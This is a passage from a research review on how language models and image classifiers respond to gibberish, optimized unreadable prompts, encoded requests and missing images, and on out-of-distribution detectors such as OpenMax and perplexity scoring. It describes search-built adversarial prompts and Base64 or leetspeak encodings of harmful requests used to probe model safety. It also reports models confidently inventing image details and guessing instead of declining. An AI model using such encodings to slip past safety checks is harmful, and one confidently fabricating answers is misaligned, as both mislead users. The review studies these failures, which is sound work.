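The search used neither of these models, so the unreadable versions contain information that several models can use and that shuffling destroys. Models could also learn from such text. After training on 1,000 unreadable instructions with normal answers, Llama-3-70B scored 74.8% on a mixed set of benchmarks, compared with 76.0% after training on the readable instructions and 62.7% after training on random tokens.

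But this search selected strings by how well a model could recover the original text from them, so it doesn't show that strings found by other searches have meaning in the same sense. The unreadable versions also contain many of the original words. One about a company's share price includes "stock", "priceungeureau", "20%" and "last". When Duan and colleagues excluded the original words from the search, the results were much worse.

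*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) argues that prompts found by search are less mysterious than they look. The study covers 208 ten-token prompts for Pythia 6.9B, each of which made the model write a particular continuation. The last token was usually important and easy to understand. For example, one prompt contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended with "they", and the model continued "attack the body's own tissues." The transition from the last token to the continuation was about as common in real text as transitions in normal prose, but most pairs of adjacent tokens within the prompts never occurred in the training data.

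About 20% of the tokens could be deleted without any effect. They were probably there because the search has to fill a fixed number of positions. If only one token in five is unnecessary, deleting a token at random should break about 80% of prompts, which makes LM Babel's fragility less surprising.

Some of the remaining tokens were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, while others were keywords with only a few substitutes, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Changing a keyword sometimes changed the continuation in a sensible way. For example, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" turned "the largest city in Arizona" into "the largest city in Canada". Normal prompts had similar properties. On average, the researchers could delete 61% of a normal prompt's tokens without changing the continuation.

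Melamed and colleagues had found little sign of fillers. Replacing single tokens with a placeholder for unknown text generally affected the evil twins more than the original prompts. The two results may differ because the studies used different replacements. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 common tokens in each position, and a filler may be replaceable by hundreds of those but not by an unusual placeholder.

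Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, extended the analysis to 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. In both optimized and normal prompts, a single token, often the final punctuation mark, had by far the most influence on the response. As in the earlier work on OPT, a simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds of prompt from a few activations. But setting those activations to zero affected both kinds about equally in most layers. In the models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for a prompt and its twin were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and became similar again in the last few. So the different activations that Kervadec and colleagues found don't necessarily mean that the model processes gibberish in a completely separate way.

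The evidence suggests that these strings combine readable clues with adjustments that suit one network. The clues set the topic and the last token sets up the next word, which would explain why some prompts work on other models. The remaining tokens raise the probability further, but small changes can undo their effect. Rakotonirina and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the prompts that transferred best contained more English words, which supports this view.

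### Gibberish instructions for newer models

Gradient-based searches need access to the model's weights and a lot of computing power. The studies above ran them on open models with at most 13 billion parameters and tested transfer on commercial models from 2024 or earlier.

*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open models with a search that needs only the models' answers. A language model wrote candidate system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. The researchers kept the prompts that led to the most correct answers and had the model write variations on them. The prompts had to be irrelevant to the task and, in one experiment, mostly gibberish, with just enough English to specify the answer format. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The first column gives the best result from seven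 standard prompts, such as one asking for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Standard prompt | Readable but irrelevant | Mostly gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7% | 32.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 31.9% | 29.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% |

The percentages suggest that the test had only about 90 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. The gain for Qwen3.5-27B is larger, but the gibberish may not have helped it reason. The questions were still readable, and the few English words about the format may have made its answers easier to score. On school arithmetic, the same model's accuracy ranged from 47% to 83% with the standard prompts and reached 92% with a readable but irrelevant one. Such large differences on easy problems probably reflect how the model presents its answers more than whether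 it can solve the problems.

The gibberish was also poor at producing one specific behaviour. When the goal was to make Qwen3.5-27B always choose option A, irrelevant but readable prompts succeeded on 99.7% of questions and gibberish on only 56.7%.

The readable prompts were often specific to one task. OLMo-3-7B solved 90% of the arithmetic problems with a prompt selected for arithmetic, but only 14% with one selected for medical questions. Batorski and colleagues also found that prompts selected for OLMo generally worked poorly on other models. Evil twins transfer much better, perhaps because they usually contain a few words about the task, which this search excluded.

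## How chat and reasoning models respond to unreadable prompts

The prompts in the previous section came from a search for a particular response. Random gibberish isn't chosen to produce any particular response, so it shows what a model does by default. Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones on random prompts, and give examples of four responses: asking what the user meant, refusing, inventing a task, and writing until the software stops the model. They didn't count how often each one happens, but they estimated how often models keep writing until stopped, using a method they call RARETRAP.

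### How RARETRAP works

A failure rate depends on which prompts a researcher tries, so RARETRAP first defines a distribution of prompts. For each prompt, it draws 200 numbers from a normal distribution and converts them into 40 tokens, using the embeddings of a small "surrogate" model such as Qwen3-0.6B. The tested model receives only the resulting text. The same numbers always produce the same prompt, and a small enough change to them leaves most tokens unchanged.

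Eshra and colleagues wanted to know how likely a response is to reach 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words of ordinary English. If only one prompt in 3,000 has this effect, a direct test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss it. RARETRAP therefore approaches the limit in steps. It tests 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest responses. It then makes small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, and accepts a change only if the new response is at least as long as the shortest of the 100. The procedure also keeps the numbers normally distributed, so the new prompts approximate a fair sample from the top tenth. Once it again has 1,000 prompts, it keeps the longest tenth and repeats the process, until at least a tenth of the responses reach 20,000 tokens. The estimate is

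p = 0.1ᵏ × n/N

where *k* is the number of completed steps, and *n* of the *N* prompts in the last group reach the limit.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the last group reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a response that long is 0.1³ × 0.335, or roughly 0.0003. The estimate took 3,700 prompts. Direct sampling with that many prompts would produce about one such response on average.

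In four comparisons on open models, the average of five RARETRAP runs agreed with direct sampling. The method assumes that a prompt always gets the same response, which was true of the open models because they always picked the most likely token. But the commercial models sampled their tokens at random, so their figures are less certain.

### How often models run on

The table shows the estimates for prompts built with Qwen3-0.6B. The last column gives the share of responses with a repetition score of at least 0.99. To compute this score, the researchers divided the number of distinct two-token sequences in a response by the total number of two-token sequences, did the same for three- and four-token sequences, multiplied the three ratios and subtracted the product from 1. A response in which only a fifth of the sequences of each length were distinct would score 0.992.

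| Model | At least 20,000 tokens | Highly repetitive |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 22.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | – |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.93% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.61% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 5.7% |
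| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% | – |

For most of these models, a typical response was far shorter than 20,000 tokens, and the median for GPT-OSS-20B was only 323. But responses that passed 20,000 tokens often did not end on their own. When the researchers raised the limit to 100,000 tokens, the share of DeepSeek's responses that reached it fell only from 16.0% to 11.5%.

Eshra and colleagues link the result for Phi-4-reasoning to its training to reason at length before answering. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-14B and both Nemotron models also reason first but ran on less often than Mistral 7B, which doesn't.

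The two commercial models, both from early 2026, are hard to compare. GPT-5.4 ran at a higher effort setting than Sonnet, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Sonnet. If blocked prompts never lead to long responses, Sonnet's rate on the remaining prompts was about 0.12%, still roughly a tenth of GPT-5.4's. When GPT-5.4 reached the token limit, its hidden reasoning had nearly always used all the tokens, so the visible answer was empty.

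The figures also depend heavily on the kind of gibberish. When the prompts came from Nemotron-Nano-9B's own embeddings instead of Qwen3-0.6B's, its rate rose from 0.93% to 54.5%. For Mistral 7B, the same change lowered the rate from 9.0% to 1.9%. The estimates are imprecise. Nemotron-Nano-9B's estimate was higher for 100,000 tokens (1.5%) than for 20,000, which is impossible for the true rates because every response that reaches the higher limit must also pass the lower one. Eshra and colleagues stress that their figures allow comparisons under controlled conditions and don't measure how often models run on in actual use.

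Length and repetition also don't measure confidence. A model stuck in a loop may give each repeated token a probability close to 1, because language models learn to continue repeated sequences, but that would be confidence about its own output rather than the prompt.

### Responses that call the prompt unreadable and carry on

Many of the long responses correctly describe the prompt as unreadable. Eshra and colleagues chose the following examples to illustrate the types of failure, so the examples don't show how common each type is.

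DeepSeek's model tried to work out the characters' numerical codes, contradicted itself several times and wrote "I'm confused" and "I think I need to stop here". It then continued for about 18,000 tokens. Nemotron-Nano-9B wrote that it should ask for clarification but that the user might expect an answer. It speculated about corrupted files and text encodings until it reached the limit.

Qwen3.5-9B got even closer to a good response. In one response, it drafted a polite message asking the user to send the text again, labelled it final, then repeatedly revised it slightly and labelled it final again. In another, it went through more than 370 things it might say it could write, from poems and dragons to parts of the body, and rejected them one by one.

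Other responses treated part of the prompt as meaningful. One prompt to GPT-OSS-20B contained a German word for sexual contacts. The model spent about 2,000 tokens repeating a question about whether a content rule applied, then refused. Phi-4-reasoning repeated the fragment "ForCanBeConverted" until it reached the limit.

A model can also give a good final answer after its reasoning has failed, so the answer alone may not reveal the failure. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning repeated itself for most of about 14,000 tokens of reasoning, then recovered and wrote a short request for clarification. On another prompt, it decided during its reasoning to make the same kind of request, but its answer turned into a long run of one musical symbol.

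### Encoded and altered text

Some text looks like gibberish but has a meaning a reader could recover. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 300 requests, each written in plain English and in six altered forms. An automated judge recorded a comprehension failure if a model misread the request, answered a different one or called readable text illegible.

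Prompts with added emojis or invisible characters had a failure rate below 1%, about the same as plain text. Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets raised the rate to 6.3%. The rate was 36.5% for "leetspeak", in which digits stand for letters, and 65.6% for Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

Mistral 7B interpreted "573p-by-573p", the leetspeak version of "step-by-step", as the dimensions of an image, 573 by 573 pixels. Given Base64 prompts, models frequently responded that they had decoded the message and then carried out an unrelated task. Mistral 7B responded to three different requests with a recipe for tomato sauce, instructions for folding a paper aeroplane and the opening lines of *Hamlet*, and Gemma 3 4B planned a pineapple-themed birthday party.

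These prompts contained a plain English instruction to decode the message and follow it. The instruction gave a clear hint about the form of the expected response, even though the model couldn't read the content. Random gibberish gives no such hint, but Mistral 7B also made up a task when Eshra and colleagues gave it an unreadable string.

Failure rates varied widely between models. Mistral 7B failed on 96.7% of the Base64 prompts, whereas Gemma 2 9B failed on 2.9% of its prompts across all formats. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because the judge recorded failures on heavily altered text more often than a human annotator did. All the requests were harmful, so the study can't separate difficulty in reading from effects specific to harmful requests.

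### Noise images and missing images

Models that accept text and images allow a closer comparison with image classifiers, because researchers can show them noise. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) used random noise as the image and asked questions to which the correct answer was "no". The models handled simple questions about objects well, but their performance dropped by 59% to 60% on average on questions about the visual context or hypothetical changes to the image.

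*Know What You do Not Know* (2025) gradually corrupted photographs and asked models to state their confidence. As the noise increased, GPT-4V first identified an ear tag correctly, then gave confused answers, and finally wrote that the image mostly showed noise patterns. Claude at first named a bridge in Kyoto with 90% confidence. As the blur increased, its answers became vaguer and its stated confidence fell, but it still answered "Lake" with 60% confidence. These are only two examples.

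Adding random noise to a real photograph doesn't seem to make models' responses longer. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025) reports that responses stayed about the same length as those to the original image, whereas small changes found by search made them much longer.

Leaving out the image has a stronger effect. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without any image. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without expressing any doubt in over 60% of cases on average. With extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such a response a "mirage". Without images, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort sometimes looped until it ran out of tokens, so the team lowered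 its effort setting for these tests.

With no image attached, GPT-5.1 answered fewer questions correctly on three benchmarks when it was told the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when it was simply asked the question. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the plain question puts the model in a different mode, in which it behaves as though it had an image and uses hidden patterns in the benchmark.

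Some demonstrations use prompts that give a model little room to point out a problem with the input. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) describes an example in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were asked which of four things was visible in a missing image and told to answer with a single phrase. GPT-5 chose a person's arm, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a striped wall.

A question about a missing image is fluent, and the model can infer from it what to invent. The results are therefore strong evidence that models can respond confidently when an input is missing, but weaker evidence about how they respond to strings with no readable content.

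### Grading that rewards guesses

The most widely discussed explanation for unfounded answers is that tests reward them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know" or a request for clarification. Any guess with a chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for declining.

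They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and should decline.

This argument concerns fluent questions that have a correct answer. Gibberish has no correct answer, so the benchmarks can't directly reward a response to it, and a habit of guessing would have to carry over from ordinary questions. Kalai and colleagues mention prompts unlike the training data as a possible cause of errors, but they don't test whether grading affects responses to nonsense.

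Other studies of fluent requests do show that models have a strong tendency to answer. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 coding requests that no program could satisfy. The models wrote code with no real basis in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. Reasoning before answering did not ensure a refusal. A DeepSeek reasoning model refused 14% of the requests, while a Qwen coding model of the same size that doesn't reason first refused 47%.

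*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) describes a similar gap with ambiguous questions. Models could recognise the ambiguity when asked to judge it, but rarely asked for clarification when answering, although Claude models did so more often than others. The responses in which Nemotron and Qwen wrote that they should ask, but then continued without asking, look like an extreme version of the same problem.

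### Repetition and invention under uncertainty

A second line of work explains why bad responses take the forms they do. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) treat repetition, formulaic text and invented facts as "fallbacks" that a model uses when it lacks the knowledge to continue. They asked models for more facts than exist, for example by starting a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five.

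Small models mostly repeated themselves, while larger or more heavily trained ones invented more facts. Within a single response, a model usually began with correct facts, moved on to invented ones and ended by repeating itself. Sampling tokens more randomly reduced repetition but made models invent more facts.

Of the prompts tested, the closest to a meaningless request was one for a list of works by someone who doesn't exist. About 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters were invented facts, compared with over 30% from larger models. None of the Pythia models declined to answer.

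The long responses to gibberish partly fit this pattern, because many begin with a sensible remark and end in a loop. But the Nemotron response that repeated itself for thousands of tokens and then recovered doesn't follow the usual order. Ivgi and colleagues tested only readable prompts, on models from 2024 or earlier, and didn't measure next-token probabilities. They suggest that a model's uncertainty might not be visible in its logits, because a fallback such as repetition may raise the logits of certain tokens.

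### Training without invalid inputs

The explanation with the most direct test on meaningless input is that training never shows models when to decline. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, develop it for questions about images. They compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores the image. The difference in their average loss is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

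where *H* is the entropy of the answer *A*, given either the question *Q* alone or the question and the image *V*. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 99% of the time and the image always settles it. Ignoring the image then costs only 0.06 nats per question, so training gives the model little reason to look. Normal training data also contains no blank or mismatched images, so nothing in the loss discourages an answer to one.

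To test this, Ahmed and colleagues showed models each training question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and one from another field. The correct response to the last three was to decline. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, answered as if an invalid image supported the question, and how often it wrongly declined to answer about a valid one.

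| Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image, wrongly declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The rates of unsupported answers are probably overestimates, because the automated judge flagged more responses than human annotators did. But the pattern still supports the explanation, as do further training runs. Training only on questions with valid images raised the overall rate of unsupported answers to 96.4%. Adding refusals of unanswerable questions about valid images still left the rate at 77.3%. Adding black images solved the problem for black images, but the model still answered 91.6% of questions about wrong images.

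All of these experiments paired an invalid image with a readable question. The equivalent test for text would be to train a chat model to ask for clarification when it receives random strings, then test it on other kinds of gibberish. Eshra and colleagues suggest training on the prompts that RARETRAP finds, but haven't tried it.

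## Letting a classifier answer "none of these"

An ordinary classifier cannot answer that a picture of static shows nothing, because softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the categories on its list. Open-set recognition lets a classifier answer that an input belongs to none of them. According to Salehi and colleagues, researchers usually test this by training a classifier on some of a dataset's categories and testing it on all of them, whereas for OOD detection they usually take the unfamiliar inputs from another dataset. The two problems otherwise have much in common, and many methods suit both.

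### Open-space risk

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha et al., 2013) gave the first formal definition of the problem. One of its examples is a classifier that learns to recognise dogs from pictures of dogs, frogs and birds. A linear classifier draws a flat boundary between the dogs and the other animals. It labels everything on the dogs' side "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training data, so it may well label a raccoon "dog" too.

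They call the region far from all the training data "open space". The open-space risk of a classifier *f* is the share of the region it labels "dog" that is open space:

R(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier answers "dog" and 0 elsewhere, *O* is the open space, and *S* is a large ball that contains both the open space and the pictures of dogs.

Suppose inputs lie on a line from −100 to 100, all the known dogs lie between 0 and 2, and anything more than one unit from that range counts as open space. A classifier that answers "dog" for everything above −1 gives that label to 101 units, of which 97 are open space, so its open-space risk is 0.96. Adding a second boundary at 4 reduces the labelled region to 5 units, of which one is open space, so the risk falls to 0.2. Scheirer and colleagues built a classifier that adds such a second boundary. A classifier that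 rejected everything would never label open space "dog", but it would be useless, so they minimise a weighted sum of the open-space risk and the error on the training data.

Volume is an awkward measure for text, which has no continuous space of inputs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) restates the risk using probabilities. If a classifier accepts 10% of OOD inputs and 95% of normal ones, its risk is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.95), or about 0.095. This version also works for text, but the result depends on which OOD inputs one expects.

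Training a classifier on an extra category of "other" inputs may not teach it to reject kinds of input missing from that category. Scheirer and colleagues quote an earlier paper's remark that "each negative example is negative in its own way". This is consistent with the experiments with RoBERTa, which learned to reject sorted sentences but then accepted most sentences with random tokens.

### How OpenMax works

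*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) introduced OpenMax, a replacement for softmax that estimates the probability that an input belongs to an unknown category, without training on examples of one. OpenMax uses the whole pattern of logits, which the paper calls the activation vector. A real photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the logit for "hammerhead" and also the logits for other sharks, whales and large fish.

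To prepare, OpenMax averages the activation vectors of the training images in each category that the network classified correctly. It then measures how far each of those images lies from its category's average and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard distribution for extreme values, to the largest distances in each category (20 in the experiments). The distribution's cumulative probability F(d) estimates how likely it is that an image at distance *d* is too far away to belong to the category.

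For a new image, OpenMax ranks the categories by their logits and adjusts the top α of them, for instance the top ten. The category at rank *i* gets the weight

ωᵢ = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · F(dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the image's distance from that category's average. With α = 10, an image far from the average of its top category has F ≈ 1, so that category's weight is only 0.1. (The algorithm as printed in the paper has 1 − F in place of F, which would penalise familiar images instead of strange ones. The formula here follows the description in the text.)

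OpenMax multiplies each logit by its weight and uses the total amount removed as the logit for a new "unknown" category. It then applies softmax to all the logits, including the new one. The table shows an example with three known categories.

| | First | Second | Third | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 6 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Softmax probability | 0.976 | 0.018 | 0.007 | – |
| Weight | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | – |
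| Revised logit | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1 | 5.6 |
| OpenMax probability | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.962 |

The first category's logit falls by 5.4 and the second's by 0.2, so the unknown category gets a logit of 5.6. If the image had been close to the averages, all the weights would have been 1 and the unknown category's logit would have been 0. The first category's probability would then have been 0.973, almost the same as under softmax.

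The system rejects an image if the unknown category wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold. It needs the threshold because an unfamiliar image with small logits adds little to the unknown category's score.

### Results on fooling images

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with AlexNet on 50,000 normal ImageNet photographs, 15,000 photographs from 360 other categories, and 15,000 of the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had produced. For one fooling image, the probability of "baseball" fell from 1.0 under softmax to 0.00 under OpenMax. For another, the probability of "hammerhead" fell from 0.98 to 0.00. The probability of "baseball" for a real baseball stayed at 0.94.

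Over the whole test, OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, or 4.3% of the total. Its F-measure, a score from 0 to 1 that combines several kinds of error, was 0.595. That score also counts ordinary mistakes, and AlexNet labels only about 57% of normal photographs correctly, so even perfect rejection would have scored only about 0.73. Bendale and Boult plot the results for fooling images separately and describe them as very good, but they give no number.

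OpenMax could reject these images because the original search had raised one category's probability without reproducing the pattern across the other 999. A search aimed at OpenMax would also have to match that pattern. Bendale and Boult expected this to be hard without making the image look like the real object, but they did not try it. They also proved that OpenMax limits open-space risk, but only in the space of activation vectors, so a meaningless picture would still pass if its activation vector were close to a category's average.

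The method's other weakness is unknown objects that resemble known ones. A shark species missing from the training data produces much the same pattern as a familiar shark.

### Scores computed from the logits

Several simpler detectors need only the trained classifier and a threshold. The most basic is the maximum softmax probability that Hendrycks and Gimpel used.

ODIN, a method from 2017, also uses the top probability but first divides all the logits by a large temperature *T*. It also changes the image very slightly in the direction that raises this probability, which tends to help familiar images more than strange ones. When *T* is large and there are *K* categories, the top probability is approximately

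(1/K) · (1 + (z_max − z̄)/T)

where z_max is the top logit and z̄ the average logit. ODIN therefore mainly measures how far the top logit stands above the average, and pays little attention to the runner-up.

This matters when two categories are alike. Suppose a photograph of a dog has logits of 12 and 11 for two similar breeds and 0 for "teapot", and a second image has logits of 6, 0 and 0. Their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.995, so the basic detector scores the first image as more abnormal. But the first image's top logit is 4.3 above its average logit, compared with 4.0 for the second image, so ODIN scores the second as more abnormal.

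Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither score. The energy score keeps this overall level:

E(x) = −ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

High energy counts as abnormal. The earlier pairs of logits that softmax could not tell apart, 20 and 18 and 30 and 28, have energies of −20.1 and −30.1. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows what energy adds:

E(x) = ln p_max − z_max

The first term is the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability, and the second is the top logit that softmax discards.

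If strange inputs produce smaller hidden states, as Kang and colleagues found, their logits should be smaller and their energy higher. But the usual training loss doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, so energy may detect strange inputs with one classifier and fail with another. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested two versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in how they were trained. The energy score's average AUROC was 0.836 with the first and 0.525 with the second, barely better than guessing. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability fell only from 0.811 to 0.775.

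Energy is also a poor defence against nonsense images optimised to raise one category's logit. Raising that logit lowers the energy, which makes the image look more normal, unless the other logits fall enough to compensate.

### An added class that wins far from the data

An ordinary "none of these" category doesn't remove the problem that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. Its logit is also a linear function in each region of the input space, and it isn't guaranteed to rise faster than the others.

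Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, solve this by giving the added category a logit that grows faster than any straight line:

z_new(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · hᵢ(x)² + b, with every wᵢ > 0

Here the hᵢ are the coordinates of the last hidden state. The logits of the other categories are weighted sums of the same coordinates, without the squares. If a known category's logit grows without limit, the hidden state must grow too, and the added category's logit eventually becomes larger because it uses the squares. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with this added category, the probability of a known category cannot approach 1 as an input moves farther and farther out. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the added category eventually becomes the most probable one in almost every direction.

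"Eventually" can mean far from the training data. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the gap between two known categories grows by 0.5 per unit, and all the training data lies within two units of the origin. Suppose the hidden state equals the distance *h*, and the added category's logit is 0.05h² − 2.

| Distance | Top known category | Added category |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
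| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |

At distance 10, five times as far out as any training example, the classifier is still more confident than it is near the training data. The added category becomes the top answer only at about distance 13. The proof therefore doesn't cover inputs at moderate distances. For those, Rashid and colleagues train the added category on a separate set of unfamiliar images, so how well it works depends on which images they choose.

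The guarantee is of almost no use for a language model. Rashid and colleagues point out that networks with layer normalisation, whose logits are bounded, don't have the problem it addresses. The added category's logit is also bounded. If the weights wᵢ and the model's learned scaling factors were all equal, that logit would be almost the same for a poem as for gibberish, because RMS normalisation gives every hidden state nearly the same length.

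### Current results on photographs

OpenOOD is a shared benchmark for comparing detectors. For ImageNet classifiers, it has two "near" datasets and three "far" ones, which Zhang and colleagues grouped by how difficult they were for detectors. The table combines their results for ResNet-50 with Lee and Kang's October 2026 averages for eleven classifiers. All figures are AUROCs.

| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | Eleven classifiers, near | Eleven classifiers, far |
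|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.772 | 0.852 |
| OpenMax | 0.748 | 0.893 | – | – |
| ODIN | 0.748 | 0.895 | – | – |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 | 0.718 | 0.785 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 | – | – |
| Mahalanobis++ | – | – | 0.799 | 0.923 |

ASH modifies the last hidden state before computing an energy-like score, and Mahalanobis++ measures distance from the training data. With ResNet-50, the methods OpenMax, ODIN and energy all improve on the maximum softmax probability for the far datasets, but none does for the near ones. The best method on one dataset also may not work on another. On CIFAR-10, ASH scored 0.753 and 0.785, while the maximum softmax probability scored 0.880 and 0.907.

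Even the far datasets contain real photographs, including some of plants and textures. The benchmark therefore measures how well a detector flags unfamiliar subjects, and a good score doesn't show that the detector would flag fooling images.

Detectors can also look better than they are if researchers tune them on images from the same unfamiliar dataset they are tested on. Lee and Kang trained a simple linear detector on hidden states, using some images from an unfamiliar dataset, and tested it on others from that dataset. With a threshold that kept 95% of normal ImageNet photographs, it missed only 5.0% of the unfamiliar ones. When they trained it on the other unfamiliar datasets instead, it missed 35.3%, because it had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. For CIFAR-100, the same change raised the share missed from 26.2% to 79.8%.

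The hardest cases come from ImageNet itself. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that show something outside its 1,000 categories, such as a tropical fish labeled "electric ray". They tried 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers. With a threshold that kept 95% of normal photographs, the best combination accepted 64.4% of these images as familiar. One classifier accepted 65.0% of them with its best detector, but only 16.9% of the images in NINCO, one of OpenOOD's near datasets.

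They had more success with models that compare images with written labels. These models can also score an image against a second list of labels, for things outside the 1,000 categories, and reject it if too much of the total similarity falls on that list. When a language model wrote the list, naming about 20 near relatives of each category, the best vision model accepted 51.3% of the images of outside objects. When the researchers supplied the correct labels, it accepted only 6.0%. The model could distinguish most of these objects from the known categories, but only when the list included their correct labels. Supplying such a list is much harder for nonsense, which has no natural set of names.

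### Which language systems have a list of classes

A next-token predictor can continue any string, so it has a list of tokens but no list of familiar kinds of input. OpenMax would need an average activation vector for each token, but "the" follows thousands of unrelated contexts, so their average would describe none of them well. OpenMax becomes usable if someone first sorts prompts into known kinds, such as coding questions and translation requests.

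Many systems built from language models choose from a list. An intent classifier labels a customer's request, such as blocking a card or checking a balance. A tool router selects which program an AI agent should run, and a judge model grades an answer as right or wrong. If these systems have to choose one of the listed options, gibberish can lead to an action or a grade, so "none of these" is a sensible option to add.

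When a general language model chooses from a list of labels, the probability it assigns to tokens outside the list can warn that no label fits, unless the software discards that probability by rescaling the probabilities of the listed labels to sum to one. This signal is imperfect because the model may have been about to start its answer with another word before giving one of the labels.

Developers can also put the extra answer in the prompt. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes prompts that list the possible intents, define an "out of scope" label and include the preceding conversation. The researchers used three open models, including LLaMA-3 70B, without training them for the task. The model rejects an input by writing the "out of scope" label, so developers don't need a separate score or threshold. The model can also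 draw on its general knowledge of what else a customer might want, which a classifier trained only on the listed intents lacks.

Sending every message to a large model is expensive. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), Zaera, Popa and colleagues start with a conventional intent classifier from a system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. If the classifier is uncertain, a language model trained for the task makes the final decision. They report state-of-the-art results on important benchmarks, including one with real out-of-scope messages from the system. Other researchers still rely on small models. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026), for example, uses embeddings from a compact text encoder.

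A two-stage system catches gibberish only if the first stage is uncertain about it. RoBERTa had an average confidence of 94.6% on text that people found meaningless. If an intent classifier behaved the same way and passed on only messages with a top probability below 90%, much of the gibberish would never reach the larger model. High scores on out-of-scope benchmarks don't rule this out, because a typical out-of-scope message is a fluent request for something the system doesn't offer, such as a recipe from a bank's assistant.

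## Flagging text that a language model finds improbable

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can compute how probable its input is. This probability is the product of the probabilities the model gives each token in the prompt, based on the tokens before it. A simple way to detect gibberish is therefore to flag prompts with a very low probability.

Long texts are less probable than short ones, so detectors use the average surprise per token, or its exponential, which is the perplexity:

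perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/T) · Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Here *T* is the number of tokens. A model can produce these probabilities as it processes the prompt, so computing the score takes almost no extra computation. If a provider doesn't expose them, a small separate model can score the prompt instead.

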